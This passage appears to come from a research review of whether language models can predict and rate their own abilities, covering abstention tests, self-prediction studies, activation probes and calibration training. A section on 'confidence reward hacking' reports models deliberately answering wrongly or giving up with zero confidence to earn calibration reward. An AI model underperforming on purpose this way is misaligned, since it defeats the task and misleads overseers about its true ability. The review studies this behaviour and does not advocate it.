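Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran such a test on the hard tasks. They first required models to answer everything and then let them decline. In some versions, the models had to consider their confidence, effort or ability before deciding.

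These decisions were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong) with recall (the share of would-be wrong answers that it declined). Each model's F1 score gives a rough estimate of how often it guessed, because precision must lie between the model's overall failure rate and 100%. The lower limit holds because accuracy rose when the models could decline. The last two columns of the table give these estimates.

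| Model | Accuracy when required to answer | Accuracy when free to decline | Would-be wrong answers still given | The same, after considering effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 72–76% | 68–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 79–81% | 49–58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 68–73% | 51–62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7% | 29.0% | 91–92% | 89–90% |
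| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 93% | 97% |

All six models guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer. Considering effort made a large difference to Claude and DeepSeek and almost none to Gemini. Gemini's ratings became more informative when it considered effort or ability first, but it still answered nearly everything. A high guessing rate can therefore mean either that a system can't detect its limits or that it detects them and answers anyway. The second is a problem of behaviour, which a user could get round by using the rating to decide whether the system should answer.

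*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a model's choices instead of a written rating. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions and could compare its choices with its earlier results.

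Many of the models did pass on more of the questions they had previously got wrong, but the effect was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Newer models generally did better. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers, which is a more direct sign of uncertainty. This measure predicted their choices better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5.

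The models often relied on misleading clues. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some also seemed generally biased against passing, even when the teammate's record was perfect. By contrast, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. It gained 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

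Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed models questions they had answered before without showing them their answers, told them those answers were wrong, and instructed them to choose different ones. A model can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman told the models in other trials that their answer had been "lost in transmission", to see how often they would change it anyway.

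Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though at best about half as often as they should have. Some may have done so by answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out this and the other alternative explanations on both question sets for only three models, all from OpenAI. The game is evidence that models have some knowledge of what they would answer, which is different from knowing whether the answer is right.

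The Delegate Game matters more to the case for validation because it shows that some models have information about their own likely success and can act on it without first writing down a rating. The weak correlations also suggest that much of a model's behaviour depends on habits from training, so a guessing rate does not measure only what the model knows about itself.

### From single tasks to an overall rating

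The main objection to this case is that nearly all the evidence compares a single system's ratings on individual tasks, whereas the health studies compared different people's ratings of their overall health.

A system can rank tasks well without knowing anything about itself. Suppose two systems have both learned that long programming tasks with many requirements tend to go wrong. Both will be less confident about such tasks than about simple ones, and both will have a good AUROC. But because they have learned the same thing, neither can use it to judge whether it is the better programmer.

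Supporters of validation by prediction can reply that this gap in the evidence is not a flaw in the method, since researchers could ask many systems for an overall rating and then test them all on the same held-out tasks. Some existing results also hint that self-ratings carry information about differences between systems. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings partly reflected each model's ability.

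The score forecasts that Cash and colleagues collected come closer to the comparison needed, but they are less encouraging. In the trivia game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 forecast the lowest score of the four chatbots and got the highest.

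## The case that a model describes AI systems in general

Language models learn from text that contains a lot about AI assistants, including what they do well, where they tend to fail and how they should behave. A model could answer a question about its ability by repeating this general picture in the first person. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this is mostly what happens. They point out that training on text supplies this picture, but nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Such an answer could help a user decide which tasks to give an AI system, but not which system to choose.

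Researchers can test this view by asking a model the same question about "you" and about AI systems in general. If the answers about "you" contain information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than the general answers do.

### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison on nine evaluations. One measured ability by accuracy on the MMLU exam. The other eight measured conduct, such as giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, breaking an airline's rules for a pushy customer, and lying under pressure. They divided each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects or types of scenario, and measured how often each model answered correctly or showed the behavior under each condition. They list 12 models, but Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro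 each appear twice, with and without hidden reasoning, so only nine are distinct.

They then had various predictors estimate the rate for each condition, and calculated the correlation between estimated and measured rates within each system. A predictor that gave the same number for every condition scored 0. They used one set of conditions to choose the wording of each question and another to calculate the main results.

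Because each measured rate comes from a limited number of attempts, Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that measurement error allows, for each model on each evaluation. They dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, where measurement error outweighs the real differences between conditions.

The table shows the average correlations. The outside analyst was a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, which received the same record of past behaviour as the model it assessed.

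| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Description of the situation | Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | Outside analyst | 0.28 |
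| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average rate, with no question asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact questions shown, the two versions predicted about equally well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

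Two of the other comparisons favour the outsiders for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. An average of many models' answers is less noisy than one model's answer, which could explain the 0.35, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading a record than some of the smaller models. Blandfort and Pawar ran fairer versions of both comparisons. When they compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the average correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for the other models' behaviour. When six smaller models each read all six models' records, their predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when the record was their own and 0.25 when it was another model's.

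Direct self-reports are weak partly because models tend not to admit bad behaviour. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0. Asking models only which of two situations would make them more likely to misbehave raised the correlation to 0.22. But a survey technique that let models report how many items on a list they would do, without saying which, produced a correlation of 0.00. If models were hiding detailed knowledge of themselves, questions about their own behaviour should have had an advantage over the general question somewhere.

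Naming the model did change the level of its answers, making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general when they saw only a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the ability evaluation, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher from a description and 2 points higher from the questions.

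This flattering shift made the models' answers less accurate on five of the six harmful behaviours. The exception was choosing wrong answers for points, where the models' estimates from a description were only 2 percentage points too low for themselves, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points above the models' own actual rates.

Larger models did not clearly give more accurate self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller models, though the confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.17) leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all 12 entries, models with higher MMLU scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

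### Why the ability results say little about self-knowledge

The ability evaluation is the closest to a self-rating of competence. It covered 57 MMLU subjects, 23 of which Blandfort and Pawar held out for the final test. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own accuracy correlated with the results at 0.43, compared with 0.40 for their predictions about AI agents in general. The average accuracy of the other models was a far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83.

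It would be easy to conclude that models know nothing about their own abilities, but there was almost nothing particular to each model for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to one model alone as follows:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average ÷ noise ceiling)²

This share was about 4% for ability and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Largely the same subjects were hard for all the models, so each model's results by subject looked much like the other models' results.

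Working backwards from 0.83 and 4% gives a noise ceiling of about 0.85, which is what a predictor with perfect knowledge of one model would have scored. Someone who knew only how other models had done would have scored 0.83. An experiment of this size could not detect self-knowledge in a gap that narrow. The ceiling is low partly because each subject had only 20 questions. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 80%, chance will typically move its measured accuracy by about 9 points.

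The result does show that models' general picture of AI systems is not very accurate, since they are poor at predicting which subjects are hard for AI systems. A correlation of 0.43 is far below the 0.83 available from other models' results, and when models were given only a description, their self-predictions reached just 0.06.

The evaluation also can't show whether better models rate themselves higher, because a correlation calculated across subjects within one model ignores that model's overall level. Yet models differ most in overall level. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and finds that a single general factor explains 75% of the variation. A global self-rating would mainly have to capture that factor, which the ability evaluation leaves out.

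Blandfort and Pawar report that, on average, models underestimated their accuracy by 8 percentage points when working from a description and overestimated it by 7 after seeing the questions. These averages don't show whether the stronger models gave higher estimates than the weaker ones.

### What a self-rating adds to other models' results

Where health researchers adjusted for diagnoses, Blandfort and Pawar use a partial correlation to adjust for other models' average behaviour. Let S be a model's self-predictions, B its measured behaviour and O the other models' average behaviour under the same conditions. The standard formula is:

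partial correlation = [*r*(S,B) − *r*(S,O) × *r*(B,O)] ÷ √{[1 − *r*(S,O)²] × [1 − *r*(B,O)²]}

The numerator subtracts the correlation that S and B would have if they were related only through O. The denominator rescales the result to account for the variation in S and B that O explains.

For ability, the average *r*(S,B) is 0.43 and the average *r*(B,O) is 0.83. If *r*(S,O), the correlation between the self-predictions and the other models' results, were 0.52, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.43 − 0.52 × 0.83, or almost 0. The self-predictions would then add almost nothing, despite their correlation of 0.43 with the model's actual results. If *r*(S,O) were 0.45 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.11.

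Over all nine evaluations, direct self-reports had an average partial correlation of 0.04 with behaviour (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14), so there is no evidence that they added anything to predictions from other models' behaviour. When models saw the exact questions, the average was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20). This is a real but small contribution, accounting for between 1% and 2% of the variation that other models' behaviour leaves unexplained, and the partial correlation was positive in only 52 of 87 cases.

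Even this small amount may not be self-knowledge. A model that reads the questions carefully might notice something about them that the average of the other models does not reflect, and an outside observer could notice the same thing.

On the other hand, the adjustment is a demanding standard because it assumes that someone has already measured other models under exactly the same conditions. Nobody will have done that for a new kind of task, so a prediction with a correlation of 0.24 may be better than nothing. But the general question would then work about as well and would overstate the model's ability less.

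### Predicting success without asking the model

A user who wants to know how good a model is overall can usually look up its scores on existing benchmarks, which turn out to predict one another well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles a large table of published scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds that two numbers per model and two per benchmark capture most of it:

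score ≈ (*a*₁ × *b*₁) + (*a*₂ × *b*₂)

The *a* values describe the model and the *b* values describe the benchmark. In the largest blocks with no missing scores, two such factors explained more than 90% of the variation. A predictor built on this pattern filled in missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points. A model's overall self-rating would have incremental validity only if adding it to the predictor reduced this error.

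Predictions of a model's scores have more room for improvement on benchmarks with longer tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) hides half of each model's scores on such benchmarks and predicts them from the rest. Some scores were predictable to within about 6 percentage points, but the typical error was 17 points for LAB-Bench, 20 for FinanceAgent and 22 for ResearchCodeBench. An accurate self-rating would be most valuable on tasks like these, where a model's other scores are a poor guide.

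Benchmark scores describe a model's overall level, not its chance of success on a particular question. To estimate that chance, researchers can train another model on a record of past successes and failures. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained the large models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions.

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. When the predictors saw only the questions, the two did about equally well. After each was trained to forecast Llama's success, Llama reached an accuracy of 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%. These two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right and a predictor that always forecast a correct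 answer would have done about as well.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence for outside predictors. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. Qwen judged which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. It also did better than predictors trained on a single model's record, which suggests that much of what makes a question hard is common to many models. It transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models.

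Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a question. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six models after each had read a question and before it began to answer. They averaged each model's activations for the trivia questions it went on to get right, and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The difference gave them a "right answer" direction, and they could score any new question by how far its activations pointed that way.

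They compared these scores with the model's stated confidence and with a text-based predictor, which was trained on the model's record on trivia and used only the wording of the question. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Text-based predictor | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
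| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On most kinds of question, the models' activations contained information about success that their stated confidence did not reflect. Stated confidence was sometimes the better predictor, and for Llama 3.3 70B it reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic. But on average it was the weakest of the three methods on four of the five kinds of question that the other two had not been trained on. No method did well on the word problems.

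That failure may come from training on trivia. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained predictors directly on mathematics and programming. The predictions from activations often had an AUROC above 0.7, and for one small mathematics model it was 0.84. Using the predictions to send each question to a suitable model from a pool matched the accuracy of the best single model on one set of mathematics problems, at up to 70% lower cost.

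The readings became less useful as a model did more reasoning. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the activation readings fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor recovered much of the loss, reaching an AUROC of 0.76. One likely reason for the fall is that a model settles more of its answer after reading the question when it reasons at length. Many current systems reason at length, so a forecast made before they begin may be based on less information.

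### Whether models have private information about themselves

The activation results don't rule out the view that a model has only general knowledge of AI systems, because another model reading the same question might produce activations that are just as informative. In that case, the results wouldn't show that the model has what researchers call "privileged access", which is information about itself that it can use and an outside observer can't.

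In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for such information in three models of similar size. They trained one set of predictors on a model's own activations and another on a different model's activations for the same questions. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

But that comparison was flawed because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A sign that one model would succeed was therefore usually a sign that the other would too. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations then predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. For mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

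The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. By design, any sign that the other model will succeed on these questions points to the wrong answer, which handicaps predictors that rely on the other model's activations. This happens only if those activations contain information specific to that model's own success. So at least some models have private information about which facts they can recall, which makes sense because models remember different facts.

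A model may contain such information without being able to report it. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether 15 models could predict features of their own answers. In one test, models predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In another, models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, was right only 32% of the time.

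The third test is the closest to a self-rating of ability. Models saw four exam questions with their answers and ranked them from easiest to hardest for themselves. Ezra and colleagues counted a question as easier if the model answered it correctly, and broke ties by how much text the model wrote. By this measure, the larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%. But if a model gets 85% of questions right, about three-quarters of pairs will be ties, so the test mostly measured how well models could predict the length of their answers rather than whether they would be right.

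When Ezra and colleagues asked models to write a question they would probably get wrong, a small Llama model offered "What is the capital of France?" and then answered it correctly. Larger models made similar mistakes with harder questions.

Across the 15 models, general ability correlated at 0.59 with the average score on the three tests. Ezra and colleagues call this "not very high" and conclude that the benchmark measures something that ordinary tests miss. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85, which is too wide a range to tell whether they are right. The correlation is also about how accurately models predict themselves, so it doesn't show whether better models rate themselves higher.

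The benchmark did not check whether one model could predict another's answers as well as the other model could predict its own. Binder, Chua and colleagues had tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, so it must have been using something the records did not contain. However, Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage often appeared only in simple settings and did not reliably extend to unfamiliar tasks.

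Later studies have mostly failed to find the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. Both improved substantially, but each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) first tested models without additional training and found that even leading ones could fail to predict simple changes in their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading statement to a mathematics problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini's in all ten.

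Training improved self-prediction in three smaller models, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign of privileged access. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, probably because Qwen was the more capable model. They did find an advantage for self-prediction when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B on one task. Most of these tests used small models, so larger ones could still have privileged access, but Xiao and colleagues trained much larger models and found no sign of it.

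Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a different approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He altered a model's activations and tested whether the model could report on its own internal state. Blandfort and Pawar describe the result as a form of introspection that grows stronger in more capable models. They found no such trend when they asked models to describe their own behaviour across many situations.

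Both findings could be correct. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's activations contain information about the response it is about to give, which the model could use when reporting on itself. In their view, its success rate over many tasks may not be present in its activations at any one moment, because that rate depends on how the model behaves on all of them.

If this is right, rating its overall ability is harder for a model than rating their overall health is for a person. A person can consider how they feel at that moment, but a model may have no comparable state that reflects how often it succeeds.

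One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next response, using a method like Binder and colleagues', and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

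## The case that accurate self-rating has to be trained or supplied

If nothing inside a model reflects how often it succeeds, a developer who wants an accurate self-rating has to supply that information. The developer can train the model on its own measured results or show it a record of those results when asking for the rating.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's self-ratings accurate. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then earns as much as a correct answer the model is sure of. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it learns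 to guess.

### Learning what to attempt

Yang and colleagues first tested models without special training, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families. Each model chose whether to solve each of 490 mathematics problems itself or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model chose to solve a larger share of the problems than it got right when it had to attempt them all. Some gap is reasonable, since a model with a 60% chance of solving each problem might sensibly try all of them. But some models chose to solve nearly everything.

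They then trained six open models to choose better. To measure what each model could do, they had it attempt every training question five times. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science questions they required three correct attempts, because a model can easily get one right by guessing. The mathematics rule is generous, because a model with a chance *p* of solving a problem on one attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ chance of earning the label, which is 67% when *p* is only 20%.

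Yang and colleagues compared two ways of teaching these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the labeled decision, either alone or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and decision, earning +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. At first the Qwen models almost always chose to solve, so repeated tries at a question usually earned the same reward and taught them nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore began with questions on which a model's decisions varied. Without that step, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

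The main measure, macro F1, averages separate F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate", so a model can't do well by always attempting the task. Another measure is the difference in the share of solvable questions between the "solve" and "delegate" groups, divided by the standard error of that difference. The table gives macro F1 before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Science, before | Science, after |
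|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the models' ability, with average accuracy afterwards at 100.8% of its original level in mathematics and 102.0% in science. Supervised training to copy decisions alone reduced those figures to 33.7% and 19.9%. Other forms of supervised training preserved more ability, but the models still made worse choices than after reinforcement learning.

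Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar work. Two Qwen models trained only on mathematics or science had to choose which of 722 Python problems to attempt. Before training, they attempted all of them and scored 0.36 and 0.41. After training, they scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Transfer from mathematics to science was less reliable. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 there, about the same as choosing at random.

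The models may simply have learned which problems are hard for AI systems in general. To check, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved the same Python problems. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the partial correlation between a Qwen model's decisions and its own success rate was 0.22 to 0.32. This is better evidence of model-specific knowledge than most studies have found, but controlling for the average of several models, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would have been a stricter test.

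A user can also get such information without training, by asking a model the same question several times and seeing how often its answers agree. With five answers, this method scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B in mathematics, close to the trained model's 0.80, and 0.75 in science, well above the trained model's 0.64. But the user learns whether the model should have attempted a question only after it has answered five times.

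### Training on a wider range of self-descriptions

Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer nine kinds of question about themselves, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly, whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, and how often some feature would appear in their output. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

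Each model's score was its improvement over a simple predictor that was given the model's typical behaviour but nothing about the particular example. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, for instance, this predictor can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. This is a sensible control for single questions, but it removes what a global self-rating is supposed to capture, because a model that could state its average accuracy exactly, and nothing more, would score 0.

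Zeng and colleagues built training examples from about 100 datasets and rewarded three open models for self-descriptions that matched their measured behaviour. All three improved overall on four datasets left out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning didn't transfer reliably. Training on long conversations helped two of the models with the ordinary questions but made Qwen3-8B worse at them.

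### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can also change the reward so that honest confidence pays. Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence *q* after each answer, and subtracted a penalty for being wrong about its chances:

- reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- reward for a wrong answer = −*q*²

An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is:

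*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*. The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood as its confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, often with one or both paragraphs removed. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

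| Questions | Reward used in training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No extra training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Familiar | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Familiar | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | No extra training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Unfamiliar | Correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

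The ability to rank answers carried over almost completely to unfamiliar questions, but much of the improvement in calibration was lost. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on those questions worse than it was with no extra training.

Other models may gain less. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

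They traced the problem to the model's behavior before training, when it gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward ratings that a model gives, so a model that almost never answers "30%" can rarely learn that "30%" would have received a higher reward.

Their remedy is a preliminary stage of supervised training in which the model practices using the whole scale. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target rating for each attempt is the average of the success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for the correct ones and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target still equals the 60% success rate. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning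 methods across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes another extension that also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning during training.

### When a model can make its rating come true

Survey respondents gain nothing by making their health ratings come true, but a model rewarded for accurate self-ratings can easily gain a great deal by predicting that it will get a question wrong and then getting it wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

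One study trained a small Qwen model with several rewards. When it used the Brier penalty alone, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence incurs no penalty. Under rewards that permit hacking, the model could give up on a question by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would make it almost perfectly calibrated but useless.

Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the calibration penalty is small enough. Suppose the penalty is twice as large as in Damani and colleagues' version. The best average reward for an honest attempt is then *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. Failing on purpose earns 0, so the model gets more reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. The table shows accuracy on a set of questions similar to Damani and colleagues'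 training set.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and standard penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The drop varied by subject. Accuracy barely fell on one set of mathematics problems, but on another it fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty.

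A smaller weakness of the standard penalty is that correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with no confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that this overlap could make training unstable for agents that use tools, and proposes a reward of at least 1 for every correct answer and at most 0 for every wrong one.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that are all maximized by honest ratings but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The trained models tended to lean toward whichever error the reward penalized less. Differences in reward are therefore another obstacle to comparing ratings between systems.

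### The moving target

Training a model to describe its own abilities can change those abilities. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60% of algebra problems and 50% of geometry problems. Its developer trains it to state those figures, but the training also changes how many problems it solves, so the developer measures the trained model and retrains the original on the new figures.

| Round | Algebra, stated | Algebra, actual | Geometry, stated | Geometry, actual |
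|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 48% | 50% | 56% |
| Second | 48% | 50% | 56% | 55% |

After the first round, the model rates itself 12 points too high in algebra and 6 points too low in geometry, and it ranks the two subjects in the wrong order. After the second, its errors are 2 points and 1 point. The process reaches a fixed point when training the model on a set of figures produces a model with those same figures. It may not reach one, because if each round changed the model's ability as much as the first did, the ratings would never catch up.

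Blandfort and Pawar found this problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own bias towards saying yes. They measured the bias as how much more often a model endorsed something when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then compared the models' predictions with their behaviour in 40 categories left out of training. The table gives the correlations and, in the last column, how much training changed the bias itself.

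| Model | Untrained predictions, original behaviour | Trained predictions, original behaviour | Trained predictions, new behaviour | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better. The clearest problem was with Qwen, which after training described its old behaviour more accurately than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, also partly describes its old self. But Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old, so training may have made its behaviour more like its descriptions. Gemma and DeepSeek barely changed, so their predictions fitted their old and new behaviour almost equally well.

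The improvement was narrow. The models' self-reports got better on a test of demographic bias, partly because training had made three of the four models behave more like other models. The models did not consistently get better at predicting their own accuracy by exam subject, though the earlier analysis suggests that accuracy had little model-specific variation to learn.

Changes in a model's ability during training matter less when they are small. Yang and colleagues measured their models again after reinforcement learning and found that 4.5% of the "solvable" labels had changed, fewer than the 5.4% they would expect from repeating the measurement on an unchanged model. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B to copy bare decisions about science questions, its decisions moved steadily closer to the old labels and further from its current ability. Zeng and colleagues tried updating the labels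 during training and found no significant benefit, probably because their training changed the models so little.

### The scoreboard objection

If a model is given a record of its accuracy, a developer can keep that record current without retraining the model. But models can copy supplied accuracy figures exactly, so a critic could say that the model is only reporting its scores, not assessing itself.

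One reply is that a self-rating can be valid even if it relies on outside information, since people also learn about their health from others. A patient may know they have high blood pressure only because a doctor measured it. People who regularly consulted medical professionals also gave more predictive health ratings.

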